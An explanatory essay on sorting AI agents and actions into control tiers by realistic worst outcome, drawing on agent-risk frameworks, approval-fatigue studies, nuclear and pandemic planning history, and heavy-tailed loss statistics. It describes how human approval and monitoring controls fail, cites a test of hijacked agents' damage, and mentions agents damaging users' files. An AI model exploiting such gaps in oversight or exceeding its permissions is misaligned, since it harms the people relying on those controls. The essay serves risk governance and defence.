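# Tiering AI controls by realistic worst outcome, and whether it misses compounding and tail harms

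## How AI controls are tiered by worst outcome, and why

Many companies and regulators sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the individual actions those systems take, into a few tiers and require stricter safeguards where a failure would do more damage. They often sort by how bad the worst realistic outcome would be. A chatbot that looks things up in a staff handbook may then need little more than a log of its answers, while a system that can delete customer records may need a person to approve each deletion.

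Risk assessors usually start from severity, which is how much damage an outcome would do, and likelihood, which is how probable it is. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), defines risk as a function of the two. It covers AI agents, which plan and take actions over several steps using software tools. Severity is higher if an agent can change data as well as read it, or if nobody can undo its changes. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to untrusted outside content.

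A control is any measure that prevents, limits, detects or reverses harm from an AI system, such as a permission limit, human approval or monitoring. A tier is one of a few ordered classes, each with its own required controls. The unit of assessment is what gets scored, which may be one action, an agent, a deployment, a model, a developer or the whole sector. The choice of unit matters because a single mistaken payment of $20 is trivial, but an agent that makes a million payments could do much more harm.

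Blast radius means everything that one failure of a system or action could damage before something stops it. It can vary widely between systems that fail equally often. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* presents a test that measures the unauthorised effects of hijacked agents by the sensitivity of what they touched, the impact of the action, its spread and the cost of recovery. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against each of two agents, but the agents' damage scores differed 89-fold.

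### The ARC framework

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, set out a tiering scheme for agents that organisations build in-house. The assessor first records what kind of agent it is and picks an autonomy level, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. The assessor then gives the agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve dimensions. Three of them bear most directly on how bad a failure could get:

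| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | A team or department | The whole enterprise or the public |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partially reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Creates or modifies content | Full authority to execute transactions |

The other nine cover the agent's autonomy, the scope of its decisions, how it chains actions over time, its reach into other systems, its memory, its control over other agents, the sensitivity of its data, harm from accumulated data or actions, and the ways data can leave.

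An agent is in Tier 3 if it scores 3 on any dimension or has autonomy level L5. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on every dimension, and all other agents are in Tier 2. Liu and colleagues also compute an average score, with 1.5 as the line between low and medium risk, but it cannot change the tier, because an agent that averages 1.5 must have at least one score above 1, which already rules out Tier 1. In practice, the highest score sets the tier. Liu and colleagues chose this design because they hold that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property.

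The tier determines the controls. Tier 1 calls for measures such as documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 calls for limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. Tier 3 calls for third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and may need board approval.

Seven worked profiles illustrate the rule. A decision-support system, which only advises a human, averages 1.42 but falls in Tier 3 because some such systems handle regulated data. Physical agents such as autonomous vehicles and surgical robots score 3 on blast radius, reversibility and action authority. A code autocomplete tool changes nothing until the programmer accepts a suggestion, but it is still in Tier 2 because it has session memory and may be exposed to confidential code. Four of the seven profiles fall in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1, so the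 scheme separates typical agents less than its three tiers suggest. Liu and colleagues respond to the criticism that the scheme is too restrictive by arguing that early flagging gives developers time to build guardrails.

They also concede that scoring is subjective, and one of their own scores illustrates the problem. They give agents that execute purchases and payments a 1 for action authority, the level for read-only or advisory agents. Under the rubric, an agent with full authority to execute transactions should get a 3, which would move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

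ARC does not score likelihood directly. Autonomy comes closest, since IMDA counts it among the factors that make failure more likely. The tier is therefore mostly a judgement about severity.

### Automatic, notify, approve

The same reasoning works on single actions while an agent is running. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes a policy with three levels:

- **Automatic.** The agent carries out low-risk, reversible, routine actions, such as a web search or reading a file, and logs them.
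- **Notify.** For medium-risk actions the user sees a notice that does not block the work, and has a short window, for example 30 seconds, in which to cancel.
- **Approve.** For actions that are high-risk, irreversible or costly, the agent stops until the user approves, rejects or changes the action.

Reversibility, scope and cost largely determine the level. Roitman adds two factors that have more to do with likelihood: how confident the agent is that it has understood the user, and whether it has taken such an action before.

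Dayos, an enterprise automation company whose case IMDA describes, uses a stricter version. It scored every type of internal IT request on the severity of a mistake, reversibility, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the middle tier, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must sign off. These tickets include diagnosing failed connections between systems. Dayos bars the agent from the top tier, the remaining 10%, which includes production deployments and security changes.

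Frontier AI developers tier whole models in a related way. They set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability that call for stricter safeguards.

### The principle and its four premises

The principle is that each item gets the controls of the tier that matches its realistic worst outcome, which is the most severe outcome left after the assessor sets aside those judged too unlikely. The principle keeps people safe only if four premises hold.

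1. **Premise 1:** Each item can be scored on its own.
2. **Premise 2:** Outcomes judged unrealistic can be left out.
3. **Premise 3:** The worst remaining outcome summarises the risk well enough.
4. **Premise 4:** If every item has the controls of its tier, the total risk is acceptable.

Real schemes depend on these premises to different degrees. ARC relies slightly less on Premise 1, because two of its dimensions ask whether harm builds up over time or across sessions. But the assessor still scores agents one by one and gives a system of several agents the highest tier found among them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. Such failures are a problem for both Premise 1 and Premise 4.

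Two other rules are easy to confuse with this one. Suppose that over some period an item has possible outcomes *i*, each with probability *pᵢ* and severity *sᵢ*, and that the assessor ignores outcomes less probable than a cut-off *ε*. Then:

- realistic worst outcome = the largest *sᵢ* among outcomes with *pᵢ* ≥ *ε*
- expected harm = the sum of *pᵢ* × *sᵢ* over all outcomes
- worst possible outcome = the largest *sᵢ*, with no cut-off

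An example with invented figures shows how far they can diverge. One agent sends 10,000 customer messages a month, and each has a 1% chance of an error that costs $50. Another makes one database change a month, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying data worth $1 million and a 1-in-10-million chance of setting off failures that cost $1 billion. The assessor ignores outcomes less likely than 1 in 100,000.

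| Rule | Customer messages | Database change |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic worst outcome, per action | $50 | $1 million |
| Expected harm, per month | $5,000 | $1,100 |
| Worst possible outcome, per action | $50 | $1 billion |

The database change needs far stricter controls when judged by realistic worst outcome, but the messages are the bigger problem when judged by expected harm, which takes into account how many there are. Expected harm requires a probability for every outcome, and for new systems those numbers may be guesses. Scoring by the worst possible outcome needs no probabilities, but an assessor can imagine a ruinous result even for a customer message, which would put nearly everything in the top tier. Other rules include one based on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

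### The case for tiering by worst outcome

The best argument for the principle is that human attention is limited. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked its users to approve commands and file changes by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so people do object when the question seems worth their time.

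Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them less watchful than they would be at work, and Anthropic was arguing for a product change. Even so, the fall over long sessions is what we would expect from the fatigue argument.

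Fatigue also leads people to switch the safeguard off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. A strict control can therefore give less protection than a milder one that people leave on.

But in the same data, testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before much fatigue could set in, so asking less often would not by itself make approval reliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found something similar among 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved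 40% of the out-of-scope ones. Those who saw only what an automated reviewer passed on approved 46%. A last group wrote standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") and then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them, although they faced about 11 prompts instead of 18. The sessions took around 11 minutes, too short to test long-run fatigue, and the last group saw only the out-of-scope actions for which they had chosen "ask". Still, the result counts against the assumption that fewer prompts automatically lead to better scrutiny.

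Roitman suggests that a system could learn its thresholds from the user's behaviour and stop asking about things the user always approves. Yet the interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, rather than trust. A system that learned from such approvals would relax its controls because people had stopped reading the requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that where approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. It proposes measuring the approvers by tracking their response times and rejection rates, and by planting errors that the system blocks before they take effect.

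Another argument for tiering by severity is that severity is often easier to judge than likelihood. An assessor can infer much of it from an agent's permissions. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete from it, however badly it misbehaves. It is much harder to establish how often an agent will misbehave. Reid and colleagues note that even for single agents there is often no scientific consensus on how to characterise failures or gauge how often they occur. When frequencies are that uncertain, a rule based mostly on severity looks sensible. The rule still depends partly on likelihood, however, because Premise 2 requires someone to decide which outcomes are unrealistic.

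Finally, applying strict controls to every action makes agents less useful. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal AI agent, says that requiring approval for every tool call would make the agent unusable in practice. The agent therefore runs internal operations freely and asks before anything that reaches outside. Anthropic's automated mode similarly allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, and a classifier checks the rest. Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) among business customers who adopted the mode, though the true effect could be smaller because teams that chose it may differ from those that did not. Cautious advice also depends on sorting tasks by risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), announcing guidance written with international partners, tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit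 them to low-risk tasks.

### Proportionality in EU law

The principle of proportionality in EU law requires the burden of the EU's own measures to match their purpose, and this includes what its regulators demand of AI companies. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate those models' systemic risks, so a regulator must decide how much testing it may ask for. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, explain the three conditions a measure must meet.

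It must be *suitable*, meaning it serves a legitimate aim consistently and reaches a minimum level of effectiveness. For a test of an AI model, that means evaluators learn something real about the risk in question. It must be *necessary*, meaning no less burdensome measure would work equally well. And it must be *balanced*, meaning its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

Mougan and colleagues apply the conditions to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, points the model to the faulty code. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in practice, but a pass is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and costs more to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. All three can count as necessary, because each achieves a level of effectiveness that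 neither of the others could match at a lower burden. Balancing then determines how much testing to require. A regulator might require the cheapest test first, and the more expensive ones only if warning signs appear.

EU law also includes the precautionary principle, which supports more testing. Mougan and colleagues reconcile the two by giving considerable weight to continuing to test until evaluators are adequately confident in their risk estimates.

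The legal test supports graded controls, but it does not specify that they be graded by realistic worst outcome. Applying the test means weighing the probability and severity of harm, confidence in both estimates, and the capacity of the company that bears the burden. An unlikely disaster can therefore count, and a regulator that wants to exclude it must defend Premise 2 on other grounds.

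## What "realistic" leaves out

Premise 2 lets an assessor leave out unrealistic outcomes, so the tier depends heavily on what "realistic" means. The word can mean at least four things: the outcome is *physically possible* (no law of nature prevents it), it is *causally describable* (someone can write down the steps that would lead to it), it has a *precedent* (something like it has happened before), or it is *probable enough* (its estimated probability reaches some cut-off).

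In the earlier example, each change the database agent makes carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million loss and a 1-in-10-million chance of a $1 billion loss. Suppose that engineers can describe the steps that would lead to the larger loss, that agents like this one are new, and that their worst failure so far cost $20,000. Suppose also that Tier 1 covers losses up to $100,000, Tier 2 up to $10 million, and Tier 3 anything larger.

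| What "realistic" means | Worst outcome that counts | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Has a precedent | $20,000 | 1 |
| Has a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 per change | $1 million | 2 |
| Causally describable | $1 billion | 3 |
| Physically possible | No clear limit | 3 |

The last two meanings can put simpler systems in different tiers. Nobody is likely to describe a believable route from a staff-handbook chatbot's wrong answer to a billion-dollar loss, but such a loss is physically possible. The chatbot would be in Tier 1 if a believable route is required, and in Tier 3 if physical possibility is enough.

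Some AI developers use "credible" and "plausible" in their safety policies, but these words are ambiguous in the same way. Nuclear regulators and British emergency planners relied on them for decades, so we can see which outcomes they excluded and what happened next.

### The maximum credible accident

In the 1950s, a company that wanted to build a reactor in the United States had to describe its "maximum credible accident" to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019) defines this as the accident that would expose the surrounding public to the most radiation, out of all those that appeared credible during the plant's lifetime. Applicants generally assumed that much of the reactor core would melt but that the containment, the structure around the reactor, would hold. This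 assumption excluded accidents that also broke the containment.

The definition contained no number. In 1959 the AEC's own licensing division complained that applicants' estimates varied widely, mostly because engineers judged the possible consequences differently. A 1961 draft rule added the aim that even an accident "not normally considered credible" should not kill a catastrophic number of people. Several commenters objected to that wording, and the AEC dropped it from the final rule in 1962. But the AEC still required reactors to be some distance from large towns, partly because worse accidents were conceivable. That distance gave people in those towns some protection even if the AEC had misjudged which accidents were credible.

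*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the AEC also tried to put numbers on "credible". A 1957 study estimated that an accident with failed containment could kill 3,400 people. From a poll of experts, the AEC put the probability of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. In the mid-1960s, a contractor with little operating data could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which could mean two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which mixed data with judgement, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless.

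Engineers then disagreed about how likely a reactor was to fail to shut down automatically after a routine disturbance. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds below one in 400 trillion, and all four American reactor vendors argued that the event was not credible. AEC staff put the chance of the shutdown system failing at about one in 1,000. One consultant reached a similar figure and had allowed for a shared cause, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, disabling the backups together. A manufacturing defect had already disabled shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

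In 1972 the AEC commissioned a much larger study, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. The team used fault trees, which start from a failure such as the loss of cooling and work back through the combinations of broken parts and mistakes that could cause it, and then combined the probabilities of these smaller failures. Regulators had long assumed that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, but the team estimated about one in 17,000. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and shared causes of failure, rather than from the large accidents that plants were designed around. Planning for the maximum credible accident had drawn attention away from the more likely causes of disaster.

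WASH-1400 had serious flaws of its own. Its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more certainty than the data allowed, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, disavowed the summary in 1979. Two months later, a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which WASH-1400 had identified as major contributors to the risk, destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island.

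Since the early 1970s the AEC, and then the NRC, had left the most severe category of accidents, "Class 9", out of environmental reviews as too improbable to matter. After Three Mile Island, Denton told the NRC's commissioners in *Accident Considerations Under NEPA* that such accidents "must now be considered credible". His staff considered moving the boundary to include them, but could not define a precise new one. They recommended dropping the classes and estimating the risk at each plant. This would take more work than the roughly one person-day previously needed for each review's accident section, and it might cast doubt on past decisions.

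### Fukushima and the design basis

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of accidents and natural hazards it must be built to withstand. TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, originally set the design-basis tsunami at 3.1 metres, the highest level measured after the 1960 Chile earthquake. It raised the figure to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres using a method Japanese engineers published in 2002. In March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site, and the water reached about 14 metres. The plant lost power and cooling, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

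Japanese scientists had not considered a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although earthquakes at least as strong had occurred in similar geological settings elsewhere in recent decades. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also describes trial calculations that the plant's operator, TEPCO, made before the disaster. These used a newer model of where earthquakes could start and gave flood levels similar to those of 2011. TEPCO was still evaluating the results when the disaster happened and had not added any protection in response. It had described a causal path to such a flood, but the plant's defences were still based on a lower estimate.

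The shaking also exceeded the plant's design assumptions, yet the IAEA found no sign that it had damaged the main safety features. Engineers had built in generous margins for earthquakes but not for floods. The harm from a wrong cut-off therefore depends partly on whether the controls still work when conditions are somewhat worse than planned.

### The UK's reasonable worst case

The UK government assesses national emergencies with a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes this as a subjective judgement somewhere between the worst thing that could happen and the most likely outcome. The department responsible for a risk writes the scenario, and outside experts and senior scientific advisers review it. Officials then score its impact, and its likelihood over the next two years, from one to five, with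 each extra point meaning a tenfold increase. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), adds that a scenario had to be "challenging yet plausible", reach a threshold of likelihood and represent the consequences well enough.

Before 2020 the government had only two such scenarios for infectious disease. The 2019 assessment projected 820,000 deaths from an influenza pandemic and 200 from any other emerging disease. The 2017 public register had projected up to 100 deaths from the second type. Covid-19, which belongs to that type, had killed about 211,000 people in the UK by the time of a debate in the House of Lords (2023).

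Officials already ranked pandemic influenza as the country's top civil emergency risk. Their scenario had almost four times as many deaths as Covid-19 had caused, though it left out any measures to slow the disease. Someone checking only the tier would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was in the preparations. Planners for influenza expected widespread illness and concentrated on coping with it, while planners for other emerging diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would contain a small outbreak. Nobody had considered a new disease that needed contact tracing on the scale of a pandemic.

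The Lords committee found the system was biased against unlikely disasters and its scores could create false confidence. It wanted the government to rely less on forecasting separate risks and more on general resilience. Hallett rejected some witnesses' defence that Covid-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan". Two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had caused recent outbreaks, so a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable. She called the absence of such a scenario "a fundamental error" and said planners should give less weight to likelihood.

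In the *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one committee member said the government had accepted all but two of the committee's recommendations. The government had also published a new resilience framework in December 2022 and included more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases in its 2022 risk assessment. Hallett welcomed the change but considered it unfinished because the government had not clearly explained how it would follow expert advice to plan for a range of scenarios. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* sets out her recommendation to stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. But the phrase is still in use, and the Hazards Forum recently answered a later Lords committee's question about severe risks "in a reasonable worst-case scenario".

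### How the line drifts

These histories suggest three ways a cut-off can exclude more than anyone intended. One is that assessors treat a lack of precedent as evidence of low probability. The expert committee that advised the UK health department in 2013 called a SARS-like event likely, but said that "no estimate of likelihood or impact" could be given beyond that. The department still based its scenario solely on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, and put the number of deaths at about 200.

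A clean record proves little about rare disasters. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can rule out only probabilities above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. An agent that has made 3,000 database changes without a disaster could still have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one each time. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean changes, and an update to the underlying model could make the old record less relevant.

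Assessments can also miss harms when one scenario stands for a whole class. Influenza stood for all pandemics, and large pipe breaks drew attention away from small leaks. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the UK assessments, told the Inquiry that it "did not realistically have the capacity" to develop several pandemic scenarios. Scoring an AI agent on its single worst failure saves effort in the same way, but two equally severe failures can need different controls. An agent that might delete data needs backups, while one that might leak data needs limits on where it can send it.

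Finally, the people who decide which outcomes count as realistic often stand to lose if they include worse ones. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The bureaucracy that regulated nuclear power was also responsible for promoting it. According to the commission, the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all electricity. In the United States, the AEC withheld an updated study with a worst case of perhaps 45,000 deaths until a lawyer threatened to sue. When colleagues proposed that Rasmussen estimate consequences as well as probabilities, one AEC commissioner quipped that if the study showed even one death, he was against it.

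The British evidence is milder. Hilton told the Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the influenza scenario reflected what was reasonable to plan for, and not only how bad a pandemic could be. That mixes up two questions, because what a department can afford to prepare for doesn't affect how likely a disaster is. Companies that tier their own AI agents have a similar incentive to choose a lower tier, since a higher one can mean outside validation, slower deployment and board approval.

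### Why some cut-off is needed

Assessors still need the cut-off. If every physically possible outcome counted, the handbook chatbot would be in the top tier along with an agent that runs a power station. Requiring a causal description would help only a little, because an inventive assessor can write a chain of events leading to severe harm for almost any capable system. A coding agent, for example, might introduce a flaw into a program that ends up in a hospital. Assessors could then no longer use the tiers to decide where to send scarce reviewers, and people asked to approve everything would soon pay less attention.

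Worst-case figures without probabilities are also a poor guide to action. The AEC's 1957 study gave opponents of nuclear power a frightening death toll, but engineers could not use it to work out whether a better valve would save more lives than a thicker wall. The critics of the UK system also accept limits on planning. Hallett acknowledges that no government can foresee everything and asks for a representative range of scenarios, which still means leaving some out.

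I think this reply justifies having a cut-off, because a tier has to ignore some outcomes. But those outcomes may still need controls, and the American rule on distance from large towns was one that covered them. For AI agents, tested backups and a reliable way to stop every copy could cover such outcomes across all tiers, with much less effort than having a person approve each action.

### What a defensible cut-off would state

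A cut-off needs a stated probability, because "credible" allowed estimates that differed by a factor of hundreds of billions. It also needs a definition of what the probability covers. In the debate over shutdown failures, AEC staff adopted informal limits of one in a million for major accidents overall and one in 10 million for any single scenario. Those limits are consistent only if there are no more than about ten such scenarios. An assessor who splits "the agent destroys the database" into 50 narrow scenarios can get each one below the limit, so the limit should apply to the whole class of outcome. Wellock also points out that confirming figures this low would take generations of operating experience. Where the evidence cannot support an estimate, the assessor should record the probability as unknown and keep the outcome in the assessment.

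The length of the period also matters. British officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, which is about 6% over the two years the national assessment covered, but about 46% over 20 years.

The number of systems a limit covers also matters. The American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix E* argues that US plants are designed for the worst natural events of the last 10,000 years, and that flooding so far beyond a plant's design "should not happen in the United States". This standard is much clearer than "credible", but the conclusion does not follow for a whole country. If 100 independent sites each had a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of a worse event, there would be about a 33% chance of at least one such event within 40 years.

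Someone who does not pay for the stricter tier should make or approve the decision and publish the reasons where security allows. The decision also needs a review date and a rule for what happens until then, since TEPCO had alarming calculations but no obligation to act on them.

For the database agent, a company might write: "We set aside a class of outcome only if its total probability, across all 500 copies of this agent, is below 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk team outside the product group makes the estimate and repeats it after every model update." The 500 copies make 6,000 changes a year, so the chance of the $1 billion failure is about 1 in 1,700 a year. That is above the threshold, so the failure now counts and the agent moves from Tier 2 to Tier 3, although the agent itself has not changed.

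## How much harm lies beyond the cut-off when losses are heavy-tailed

Even a precisely stated cut-off leaves some harm out of the assessment, and how much depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. If a loss ten times larger is thousands of times rarer, a company can ignore the rarest outcomes and miss little of the expected harm. If it is only 13 times rarer, those outcomes can account for most of the expected harm, and Premises 2 and 3 both fail.

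### The share of expected loss beyond the cut-off

Let *X* be the loss an agent causes in a year. A company picks a small probability *q*, such as 1%, and takes the realistic worst outcome to be the loss *c* that *X* exceeds with probability *q*.

In an exponential distribution with an average loss of *m*, large losses quickly become very rare:

P(*X* > *x*) = e^(−*x*/*m*)

A loss of more than ten times the average has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme losses, though rare, carry a large share of the expected total. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give a definition equivalent to:

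P(*X* > *x*) = (θ/*x*)^α, for *x* ≥ θ

Here θ is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. Doubling the loss divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α, however large the loss is, so a lower α means a heavier tail.

To find the expected loss from outcomes beyond *c*, we multiply each loss above *c* by its probability density and integrate. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, this gives αθ^α *c*^(1−α)/(α−1). The whole expected loss is the same expression with θ in place of *c*. Dividing the first by the second leaves (θ/*c*)^(α−1), and *q* equals (θ/*c*)^α. For an exponential distribution, the outcomes beyond *c* contribute (*c* + *m*)e^(−*c*/*m*), and *c* equals −*m* ln *q*. The shares of expected loss beyond the cut-off are therefore:

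- Pareto: *q*^((α−1)/α)
- exponential: *q*(1 − ln *q*)

Suppose three agents each have a realistic worst outcome of $1 million at *q* = 1%, but their losses follow different distributions.

| Distribution of losses | Share of expected loss beyond the 1% cut-off | Average loss when it exceeds $1 million | Share beyond a 1-in-100,000 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | $1.2 million | 0.01% |
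| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | $3 million | 2% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 66% | $11 million | 35% |

The realistic worst outcome puts all three agents in the same tier, although losses past the cut-off are on average nine times larger for the last agent than for the first. This is a problem for Premise 3. The average in the third column is the expected shortfall, which some risk managers use instead of the realistic worst outcome. Premise 2 holds up well for the exponential agent but fails for the agent with α = 1.1, where even a cut-off a thousand times stricter leaves out about a third of the expected loss.

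Controls designed for a $1 million loss might also absorb the first million of a larger one. If we count only the excess, the shares beyond the 1% cut-off fall to 1%, 14% and 60%. The exponential agent's share, already the smallest, falls the most proportionally.

If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the share is undefined. At α = 1, losses between $1 million and $10 million add as much to the expected total as losses between $10 million and $100 million. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit.

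### Why past losses look reassuring

A company that estimates its average loss from its own records instead of these formulas may get a figure that is far too low. Suppose it has records covering 50 years of agent operation, perhaps from 50 agents running for a year each, and that the losses are independent. There is a 60% chance that none of them exceeded the 1% cut-off. If α is 1.1, the average loss in such a record will typically be about a third of the true average, because losses above the cut-off make up most of the true average and the record contains none of them.

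The largest loss on record is no safer as a guide. Whatever the distribution, there is an even chance of a new record over the next 50 agent-years. With exponential losses, a record-breaking loss exceeds the old record by only *m* on average. With α = 1.1, a record-breaking loss averages 11 times the old record.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, measured this effect for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million. When they fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the largest epidemics, with the world's population as the upper limit, the estimated average rose to about 7 million.

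More data may not help much. Chen and Wang explain that when α is 1 or less, sample averages do not converge however many losses we record. Taleb argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that decisions about such risks should not depend on an expected average or a single estimate, unless there is a real reason to think the case is different.

### Evidence on pandemics and cyber losses

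Cirillo and Taleb estimate α for pandemic deaths at about 0.62, low enough for an infinite mean if deaths had no upper limit. They based the estimate on the roughly 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. With so few cases, the approximate 95% interval is wide, running from 0.4 to 1.7, and includes values with a finite mean. Their result still held in 10,000 trials in which they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%.

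The choice of curve is also debatable. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) shows that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows the bell curve, fits the same epidemics almost as well. A lognormal always has a finite mean and gives the most extreme events a lower probability. Even so, if the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 2, 37% of the expected loss lies beyond a 1% cut-off.

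Cyber losses are closer to what an AI agent might cause. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found tail indices below 1 across business sectors, which imply an infinite mean. Chen and Wang cite two other studies with values of 0.6 to 0.7. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) used a large French database and found an index of 1.24, with a margin of 0.025. At that value the mean is finite, but 41% of the expected loss still lies beyond a 1% cut-off. Under any of these estimates, ignoring losses beyond the cut-off would miss substantial harm.

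These studies mostly measure losses to single organisations. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied incidents that hit several organisations at once. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and found more than 150 such incidents behind over 5,000 claims. Their fit implies an α of about 0.74, so an incident ten times larger is only about 5.5 times rarer. They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, costing perhaps $200 billion, would happen about once in 206 years.

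Henderson and colleagues find this reassuring for insurers, since five natural disasters have each cost more than $100 billion in the last 20 years. It is less reassuring for a tiering scheme, because an assessor who ignored anything less likely than 1% a year would leave the event out. The estimate is also very rough. Henderson and colleagues counted victims because they lacked full data on economic losses, and a lognormal distribution fitted about as well. The estimated return period of 206 years had a standard deviation of 621 years. They suggest that real losses may level off as people react, as when companies not yet infected by NotPetya switched off their computers during the attack.

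Heavy tails are common in less dramatic failures too. Chen and Wang report a study of banks' operational losses, such as those from errors and fraud. It found tail indices between 0.7 and 1.2 in eight lines of business. Six of the indices were below 1, but only two were significantly below it. Another study found that cost overruns in IT projects can have an index of 1 or less.

### Evidence on AI incidents

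Evidence on the tail of AI harms is thin. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found that the number of reports per incident had a heavy tail, with an exponent of 2.53. This measures publicity rather than harm. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed severity ratings for 1,498 incidents. Severity was most concentrated in a minority of incidents for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. However, the ratings only rank incidents by severity, and calculating a tail index requires knowing how much worse one rank is than another.

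*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over those two years, but the largest losses seem to have grown over a similar period. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

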